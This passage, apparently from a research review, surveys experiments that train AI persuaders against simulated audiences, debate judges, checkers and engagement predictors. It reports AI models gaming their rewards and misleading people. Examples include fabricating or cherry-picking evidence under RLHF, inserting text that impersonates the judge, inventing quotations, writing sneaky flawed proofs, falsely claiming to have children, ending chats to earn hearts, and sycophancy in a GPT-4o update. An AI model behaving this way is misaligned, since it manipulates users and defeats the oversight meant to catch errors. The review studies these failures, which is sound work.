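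There are also good reasons to expect little from this training. The preference pairs came from the arguments the model had already trained on ten times during imitation. The researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points, which made the set even smaller. A gap of that size can reflect who happened to read each argument, so some pairs may have taught the model to prefer the weaker one. The researchers chose the training settings by having a DeepSeek model judge whether the output was coherent or gibberish, so they never tuned the settings for persuasion.

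Readers also couldn't reply to the texts, which they had at least 45 seconds each to read, so the model couldn't benefit from any skill at answering objections. GPT-4, given the same personal information and told to persuade, did no better than the neutral text, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 percentage points in the British experiments. The texts, questions or rating scale may have made persuasion hard to detect in this study.

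Its follow-up analysis is also puzzling, because it predicts less change from the preference-trained model than from the imitation model at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, although the two averages in the table are nearly identical. The experiment is decent evidence that a small, recycled set of preference pairs isn't enough to build a better persuader, but it provides very little evidence about RL.

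### RL against a model of human choices

The clearest case of RL training on a model of people carrying over to real people involves no conversation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI systems, which they called adversaries, to steer people's choices in three simple games.

The researchers first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a game normally, so that it predicted each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then kept that network fixed and trained the adversary against it with RL. Finally, they used the trained adversary to control the game for new human players.

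In the first game, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each pick, the adversary sets whether each square will pay. Its goal is to get the player to favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 payments to each. Because both squares have the same number of payments, we would expect the player to pick the target about half the time without steering.

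The adversary learned to assign the target's payments when the player was likely to pick the target. It assigned the other square's payments when the player was unlikely to pick that square, so the player never saw most of them. The network fitted to 484 people picked the target 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people picked it 70% of the time. The gain over the 50% baseline was about three-quarters as large with the new people as with the network.

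Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards but a poor model of people. In training, it did nearly as well as the other adversary, with 73.4% of picks, but it lost most of its advantage against the network fitted to people, where it got only 58.1%. This comparison took place in simulation, but it shows clearly why a developer can't judge an audience model by a high training score.

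In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. By reordering the symbols, the adversary raised the average number of mistakes over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7. It did this without seeing how the individual player was doing.

The third game is the closest to persuasion because it depends on trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor gets 20 units of money and can send some to the adversary. The amount sent is tripled, and the adversary decides how much to return. An adversary trained by RL to earn as much as possible returned a lot in the early rounds to win the investor's confidence, then returned less and less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more from people than a partner that returned random amounts did, though slightly less than it had earned in simulation. A second adversary, trained to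 equalise the two players' earnings, also succeeded.

These games suit the method much better than conversation does. In the first game, the adversary has only four moves at each step and the player has two, so records from a few hundred people cover most of what can happen, whereas a persuader can write practically anything. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their models predict human behaviour poorly if the adversary pushes people into situations missing from the original data. They kept their networks very small to limit this problem, and suggest collecting new data and retraining if the adversary fails. The adversary also controlled what the players earned, whereas a chatbot can usually influence people only through what it writes.

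### RL in conversation

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook tried a similar approach to negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), before modern chatbots existed. They trained a program to imitate people bargaining over a few objects, then used RL to improve it against a fixed copy of that imitation. The program learned to bargain harder, but people were more willing than the simulated partner to walk away without a deal.

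Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, applied RL to fundraising, starting from the same 1,017 conversations about Save the Children that Zeng and colleagues later used. The human fundraisers in those conversations often did badly, so there were few good examples to learn from. Hong and colleagues had a language model read each finished conversation and suggest better things the fundraiser could have said at various points. This is easier than planning ahead, because the donor's reaction is already in the transcript.

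A second model then imagined the rest of the conversation after the improved line. General chatbots were too agreeable when playing donors, so the researchers trained this model on the real conversations. They trained another version on only the least successful quarter, to represent difficult donors. A language model estimated how much each imagined conversation would have raised. The persuader, a Llama model with seven billion weights, learned from this enlarged collection by offline RL, which uses a fixed set of recorded conversations rather than live ones.

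Fifteen people then talked to the persuaders. Each could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. The researchers also tested the persuaders on GPT-3.5 playing donors, using four different personalities.

| Persuader | Average donation from people ($) | Average donation from simulated people ($) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the rewritten conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 0.35 | 0.51 |
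| RL on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The fairest test of RL compares the first two rows, because both persuaders learned from the same rewritten conversations. RL raised donations by 34 cents with simulated donors and 22 cents with people, so about two-thirds of the gain seems to have survived. However, the RL persuader's lead over GPT-3.5 with instructions shrank from 45 cents in simulation to 6 cents with people.

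Both human comparisons are too small to rely on. Each persuader had at most 45 conversations with people, and individual donations varied so much that a difference of less than about 25 cents could easily be due to chance. The simulated donors were also a tougher audience, since half of them were unfriendly or sceptical. The human results don't support Hong and colleagues' claim that their method greatly outperforms existing systems in a study with real people.

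The sample conversations suggest what the training changed. GPT-3.5 tended to give up as soon as someone expressed doubt about charities, while the RL persuader addressed the doubt and asked again. The RL persuader also falsely told one parent that it had children.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot against a reward model fitted to people's ratings. The aim is usually approval rather than persuasion, but if people approve of answers that merely sound right, RLHF could teach a chatbot to be convincing whether or not it is correct.

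*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. A small Llama model was given questions about long stories, and for each it chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it by RL against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the story and the argument to decide which answer was right. They were paid twice as much for a correct decision.

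Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people agreed with it more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the Chatbot Arena one. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, agreement rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. Those figures leave out all other questions, so the rise in overall agreement is a better measure of how much more persuasive the model became. After training, the model made up supporting evidence or picked it selectively, and its arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

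In a second task, a model wrote computer programs and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they simulated the audience with a rule that rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests available. Passing these tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did. After training, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although hardly any more of them worked.

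*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the story questions. The code cut each story to a short opening, so the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't distinguish true arguments from false ones.

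When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer Llama model and full stories, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but neither did it fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people, retrain with the other reward model or rerun the programming task, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems.

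This criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches chatbots to mislead people, but it weakens the experiment less as evidence about persuasion. A model that can't find the right answer, and is rewarded only for how its argument sounds, is in much the same position as a persuader with a side to argue. The training was an accidental version of RL for persuasiveness, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points among people who had the story in front of them. That rise is striking, but it comes from one small group of readers, a weak model and a three-minute time limit.

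### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a persuader by RL against simulated people and then measured whether real people changed their opinions. In 2026, Liu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues all trained persuaders this way, but tested them only on language models. A brief search of preprints and the web found no 2026 study that combined this training with a measurement of opinion change in real people, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

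El and Zou came closest with their work on sales pitches, but they didn't use RL, and they asked people about buying rather than about their opinions. Suh and colleagues used RL and tested the result on people, but they trained helpful assistants rather than persuaders.

The missing experiment would compare a trained persuader with the same model before training. About 3,100 people would be enough, the same number needed to detect a 2-point difference between two messages, and the 2026 trials had more than twice that many participants. A good version would include one persuader trained on a role-playing chatbot and another trained on a simulator built from human conversations, because the results so far suggest that the choice of simulated audience matters a great deal.

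Most of the clear gains in the table come from audience models built from records of people or fitted to how people behave. Role-playing simulators have one small success, with the sales pitches, and one clear failure, with the assistants. The gains are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared across rows.

| Study | Audience model | Optimiser | Test on people | Gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
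| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | Predictor trained on 56,283 conversations | Best of 12 replies | Political opinions after a chat | 2.3 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial models | The same predictor | Best of 12 or 20 replies | Political opinions after a chat | 0.6 pp |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | None; pairs of arguments that people had rated | Preference optimisation | Opinions after reading, 351 people | None detected (*d* = 0.03) |
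| Dezfouli and colleagues | Network fitted to 484 people's choices | RL | Choices between two squares, 157 people | 20 points, from 26 in simulation |
| Hong and colleagues | Model trained on 1,017 fundraising conversations | Offline RL | Donations, 15 people | 22 cents over imitation, from 34 in simulation; could be chance |
| Wen and colleagues, story questions | Reward models trained on people's judgments or votes | RL | Agreement with the model's answer, 35 people | 6.0 to 9.4 points |
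| Wen and colleagues, programs | A rule imitating how people check code | RL | Approval of the program, 10 people | 14.3 points |
| El and Zou | GPT-4o-mini playing shoppers | Training on winning pitches | Choices between sales pitches, 38 people | 6.2 points, from 5.9 in simulation |
| Suh and colleagues | Role-playing chatbot | RL | Preferences between assistants, 283 people in all | None detected (0.6 points) |
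| Suh and colleagues | Chatbot trained on human messages | RL | The same comparison | 8.1 points |

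## Training against debate opponents and judges

Most of the simulated audiences described so far heard from a single persuader. In self-play debate training, the persuader argues against a copy of itself that defends the opposite answer and earns a reward when the judge picks its side. Both copies share the same weights, so every update that improves the persuader also improves its opponent.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally skilled opponent. Most later experiments have therefore measured how often the judge reaches the right answer, rather than how much anyone's opinion changed.

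### What an opponent changes

Suppose two honest debaters each win half the time, and one of them starts citing an expert who doesn't exist. If the opponent ignores the citation, that debater's chance of winning rises to 70%. A persuader that argued alone would learn to invent an expert every time. But if the opponent can show the judge that the expert is made up, the chance of winning might fall to 20%, and training would remove the habit.

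If the judge can't check whether an expert is real, the opponent does better by inventing one too. Each debater then wins 50% of the time again, and either would fall to 30% if it alone stopped, so both keep inventing experts. The self-play win rate is 50% whether both debaters are honest or both are lying, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

An opponent therefore limits exploitation only when it can find the flaw and the judge can confirm it.

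### Debates about stories the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Software marked every quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a scoring model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge.

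| What the judge had to go on | Model judge's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48 | 60 |
| One debater, who defended the right answer half the time | 54 | 78 |
| Two debaters on opposite sides | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues compared 20 versions of the debaters and found that the more persuasive ones led model judges to the right answer more often. With only one debater, more persuasion made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasive arguments helped wrong answers more than right ones. The study measured both trends with model judges, so its claim that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers is better supported for model judges than for human judges. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

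Much of this depends on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about stories, using a form of preference optimisation instead of full RL. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and the software continued the debate from each one to the end. The judge's final confidence determined which speech counted as better and by how much. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates, and it saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

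The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a persuader that argued alone. It convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The debater learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, while the lone persuader learned to quote 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. In the lone persuader's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. The debaters' win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone persuaders. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the lone persuader learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

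That is the best evidence here that an opponent improves transfer, but both judges come from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The lone persuaders' win rates also varied less over training, which would lower the correlation even if their skills transferred just as well.

The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was equally accurate when each side gave only one speech and nobody could reply. It was 75% accurate when it read two one-sided arguments together, compared with 77% for real debates. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence on both sides, although having an opponent may still have discouraged tricks during training.

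A small experiment hints that the link between winning and truth might not last. For a 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi evolved the debaters' prompts without changing the models' weights. The judge was again a model that couldn't read the story. The software started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal, and repeatedly replaced the losers with variations on the winners. In a test on ten questions, verdicts tended to be more accurate for prompts that won more debates (a correlation of 0.89). But in a run with 100 questions, the deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two of 20 generations.

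### Weaker judges with nothing hidden from them

Hiding a story from the judge makes debate look useful partly because the debaters supply facts the judge lacks. In more recent experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution but is less capable than the debaters. These experiments also replace the two assigned sides with a solver, which proposes the solution, and a critic, which comments on it.

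*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles without training any of them. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing in any pair. Where the critic didn't help, it was hardly better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked less of the work once the critic had given an opinion. This explanation of when critics help is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers that adds mathematics, describes the condition for critics to help as a minimum level of ability in the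 judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-k selection in 2026 as a substitute for debate training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions and criticisms for 28 questions, and smaller models judged them. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms had no clear effect. An ordinary critic therefore gave nearly all the protection, at least against the fairly weak pressure of selecting among ten or twenty drafts.

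RL applies much more optimization pressure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. It saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself.

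When the solver worked without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic training alongside it, the solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but staying near the peak is useful for persuasion, where developers have no answer key they can use to detect when training has started to go wrong.

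The critic could exploit the judge too. The judge favoured longer criticisms, and in early runs the critic's grew until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debate training will normally end with a model exploiting the judge. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything.

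They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the question. When allowed to reply, the solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Both sides relied on emphasis, much as both debaters relied on invented experts in the example above. The reply still made both the judge and the solver more accurate, so an opponent can help even when neither side argues well.

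Kenton and colleagues cite a less successful concurrent experiment, in which RL made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly won by raising spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the solver could answer before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited how long its solver could reason.

Some of their smaller experiments bear more directly on persuasion. In one, the judge compared two solutions side by side with no critic, and the solver learned to exploit it even faster, so competition alone evidently doesn't prevent this. El and Zou's simulated shoppers also compared two messages without a critic. In another of the smaller experiments, the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, and skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because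 a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If that is also true of simulated audiences, a persuader could learn a trick on one political issue and use it on all of them.

They also trained a critic to convince the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so even in mathematics, knowing the truth and persuading someone of it were different skills.

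### Training a solver against a checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the results of a related method on people. They first used RL to reward a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, the model's solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made nearly twice as many errors as before.

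They then trained the model against a much smaller checker, which had to predict whether a solution was correct. The model was rewarded for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the checker on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so unlike a debate judge with fixed weights, it could learn from the tricks that had just fooled it.

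The model trained only against a small checker, with no people involved, but the training also affected how well people could judge its solutions. Over successive rounds, people checked the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, as the model learned to make mistakes that both they and the checker missed. The early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while the later ones might contain one wrong step in an otherwise sound argument.

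This suggests that deception learned in simulation can carry over to people, but the evidence is thin. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, and people still caught most of the errors. In another version, the model was rewarded only for convincing the checker, which is closer to how the persuaders in earlier experiments were trained. A pilot with similar flaws found no significant change in people's accuracy.

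The method also needs an answer key, because the sneaky role requires solutions known to be wrong, and most political opinions have no such key. The helpful role's solutions were also less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by training a second model to rewrite the first one's solutions so that they are easy to check.

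### Complete debating systems

IBM's Project Debater was the earlier benchmark for machines that debate in public. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes how Project Debater searched a huge collection of texts for relevant claims, grouped them by theme and delivered short speeches to a general audience in a live debate with a human. The debate used a simplified format that IBM designed for the purpose.

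Roush and colleagues built DeepDebater for American competitive policy debate, where teams give eight speeches, quote heavily from published sources and try to persuade a specialist judge. The system uses prompting rather than RL. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini search more than three million pieces of evidence from student tournaments, draft arguments and criticise one another's drafts.

Five experienced debate coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments with three written by people, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the quality of DeepDebater's arguments at 4.32 out of 5 and the human ones at 3.65. No person judged a whole debate. With Gemini as the judge, DeepDebater won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against cases that people had written in advance. It won 80% with Claude as the judge and 83% with GPT-4.1, though 83% isn't a possible result for 20 rounds that each end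 in a win or a loss. Nobody measured whether listeners changed their minds, so the evidence doesn't justify the word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title.

### From winning debates to changing minds

Because the reward is for winning, a debater can earn it while barely changing anyone's mind. If one debater moves a listener 20 points and the opponent moves the listener 18 points back, the first debater wins, though the listener has moved only two points. A persuader who moves someone ten points in a private chat has changed that person's mind much more, but would get no reward for doing the same in a debate if the opponent then moved the listener 11 points the other way. Debaters can also win by discrediting their opponents, which is no use in a conversation with only one persuader.

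The audiences differ too. Khan and colleagues' judges were answering questions about stories they had never read, so they had no opinion to defend. They were paid to read the arguments and choose between two answers, one of which was correct. Someone discussing a tax may have money at stake, be loyal to a party, or have no interest in continuing. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions with no objective answer.

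Truth gives a persuader less of an advantage when there is no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure. Arguments for false claims did worse when people were already confident of the truth, but only about 12% of first answers were both confident and right. People gave 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones.

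Some debating skills should still carry over to ordinary conversations. Arnesen and colleagues' debater learned to cite more evidence, and in the 2025 British trials, instructing AI to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive in ordinary conversations. Human debaters are an imperfect comparison, but in the 2026 trials, elite debaters moved strangers only about a point further than crowd workers selected for success in such conversations. Years of persuading judges seem to help with ordinary people, but not much more than a little practice on those people directly.

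Debate training probably isn't the quickest way to build a persuader for private conversations. Training against an opponent discourages claims that someone could expose, even those that would work on a person who hears only one side. A company that wanted only sales or votes would therefore have reason to remove the opponent. It might keep one if its audience would also hear from a rival, since a persuader trained this way should do better when someone argues back.

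None of these experiments measured that, or any other change in a person's opinion. A developer could train for it by having a second model reply to the persuader, then rewarding the persuader for the change in opinion that remains. If a simulated voter goes from 40 to 55 after hearing the persuader and back to 48 after hearing the reply, the reward would be 8 points instead of 15.

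## Systems optimised for clicks, purchases and conversation time

Companies that run advertising platforms and chat apps already record how millions of people respond to each message. They can train a predictor on those records, optimise text to score well on it and test the result on live users. Their tests measure what people do, such as clicking, buying or coming back the next day, and none of the tests described here measured whether anyone had changed their mind.

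### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser types in some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

The reward model was trained on about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisement texts to predict which text in a pair would get more clicks. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience, and each pair came from such a set. Any difference in click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, was therefore most likely due to the text.

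On new pairs it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores and click rates are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, lower than the 0.3 in the illustration of best-of-k selection. Noise in the clicks is probably part of the reason for the low accuracy. Some texts had only about 2,000 views, and at a click-through rate of 3%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate of such a text by about 13%, which could easily put the worse text ahead.

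Jiang and colleagues then used RL to train a Llama model with seven billion weights against this predictor, with penalties for long text and for moving too far from the original model. The predicted reward kept rising, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Because of this overoptimisation, they went back to an earlier version of the model, chosen using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

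For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). The rate was about 3.3% rather than 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The predictor was not much better than chance at ranking pairs, but it was still good enough to produce a gain with real people.

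The experiment compared advertisers' results with each tool rather than comparing the text directly. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, and because Meta's system favours the variations that do best, the extra variations could explain some of the gain. But advertisers could also ignore the suggestions, which would make the difference between the two models look smaller than it was.

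Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to reward purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data were too noisy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, came closer to rewarding purchases, using search advertisements on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Their reward model predicts how often a view leads to a click and then to a conversion, meaning a purchase or whatever else the advertiser wants. In live traffic, the RL-trained model raised conversions per view by 9.19% over an older system, compared with 5.25% for a model trained by imitation. The RL-trained model therefore produced about 3.7% more conversions per view than the imitation-trained one, though the paper gives no margin of error.

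Wang and colleagues also tested the conversion reward with few other constraints. Adding it to basic rules about length and format raised predicted conversions from 0.128% to 0.450%, but the variety score fell by more than half, and a combined score for accuracy, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658. El and Zou saw a similar trade-off in some of their simulated social media posts.

The complete system also rewards variety and accuracy and penalises exaggerated or misleading claims. Its predicted conversion rate was 0.203%, less than half of what the predictor alone would have encouraged. That is still 59% above the predicted rate for the version trained only on length and format, whereas the live gain was 9%. The two comparisons use different baselines, but we would expect this gap if the predictor overrates optimised text.

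The model still achieved a gain in live use despite the penalties, and 94% of its advertisements passed Baidu's compliance screening, compared with 83% for the imitation model. Advertising platforms have reasons to use such penalties, since regulators can punish misleading advertisements and people stop responding to phrases they see repeatedly.

### A simulated marketplace

Alibaba trained a system on simulated customers well before language models could play that role. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator of the company's shopping site, Taobao, built from about 400 million records. One network generated customers and their searches, and another determined whether each customer would buy something, turn the page or leave. A third classified sessions as simulated or real, and training the simulated customers to be classified as real made them more realistic.

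The system in training chose a set of numbers that controlled how the site ranked products, and it earned a reward of 1 when a customer bought something. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful RL algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. The simulator was most accurate when the ranking settings resembled those in the historical data, which were mostly small numbers. They therefore reduced the reward for large ones:

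adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(size − μ, 0))

Here size is the overall magnitude of the settings, μ is the size above which the penalty applies, and ρ is the penalty's strength. With the values they used (μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1), a size of 0.51 would cut the reward for a purchase from 1 to 0.67. The KL penalty in language model training has the same purpose.

On the real site, the system trained with this constraint consistently beat the one trained without it. It also brought in over 2% more revenue than systems trained directly on past purchases. About 10.1% of its result pages led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the alternatives.

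Shi and colleagues also trained a system on one day's simulator and tested it in simulators built from later data, where its advantage shrank. When they built the simulators by a simpler method that only copied customers' recorded choices, the trained system did worse than random ranking after a month.

Taobao's system sold products by changing what customers saw first, without presenting any arguments. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the simulator because the system's actions had no effect on what the customer did in the next round. A simulated conversation with that flaw would be useless for training a persuader, because each of the simulated listener's replies has to depend on what the persuader just wrote.

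More recent systems use language models, but they also mostly change what people see. *SimGym* (2026) sends simulated shoppers, with profiles based on real traffic, to browse different versions of an online shop. Across 50 real changes to shops, the simulated and real effects on how often people added items to their basket agreed strongly. This is encouraging for testing designs in simulation, but nobody trained a system against these shoppers, so the result doesn't show how well they would hold up if training exploited their errors. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes a language model that predicts users' interests for an advertising system. In a seven-day test covering about 40 million users, the model raised revenue by 1.35%.

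### Chatbots optimised to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. They needed no human labellers, because the app's records showed where each conversation had ended. The app then used best-of-k selection with four drafts per reply.

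This made conversations about 51% longer when the reward model was trained on 12 million replies, and 70% longer in the best case. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, more than twice as much as making the reward model ten times larger. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%. But extra drafts take time to write, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The paper still has an "X" in place of some results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

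Irvine and colleagues also tested three reward models with new users for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The person will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The person won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Some replies apparently keep people typing without making them want to return. Conversation length is therefore an unreliable measure even of how much people like a chatbot, let alone of its effect on their opinions.

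Irvine and colleagues hoped to alternate between retraining the chatbot and retraining the reward model, each time on the latest conversations. Meta has since done something similar with the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. For each new version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, retrained the reward models and used them to train the chatbot, partly by RL.

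Seven of the eight releases raised engagement in week-long live tests. The largest gain in breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the characters, was 8.8%. The largest gain in depth, a measure of how much people used them if they used them at all, was 18% or 19% (the paper gives both). Some of the gains came from changes other than better conversation. For example, letting characters send pictures without being asked contributed to a 2.1% rise in breadth.

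The exception was the twelfth version, a clear case of overoptimisation in a live product. On conversations from the public, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations with Meta's own testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Real engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the characters used far more emojis. Meta's team now treats a very high score as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

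### Hearts, thumbs-ups and flattery

Chatbot companies can also train on the reactions that users volunteer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the hearts that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts it received.

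None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. When Han and colleagues added predicted hearts to the reward, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the assistant's helpfulness score by 16% and raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one.

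The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this because it came from assistants with no incentive to end conversations early. Han and colleagues think most of the change was a more cheerful tone. But the assistant may have gained some of the extra hearts by steering people towards the moment when they usually leave one, which would change the audience's response without making the assistant any better.

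OpenAI had a more serious problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

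The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive signals from users. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

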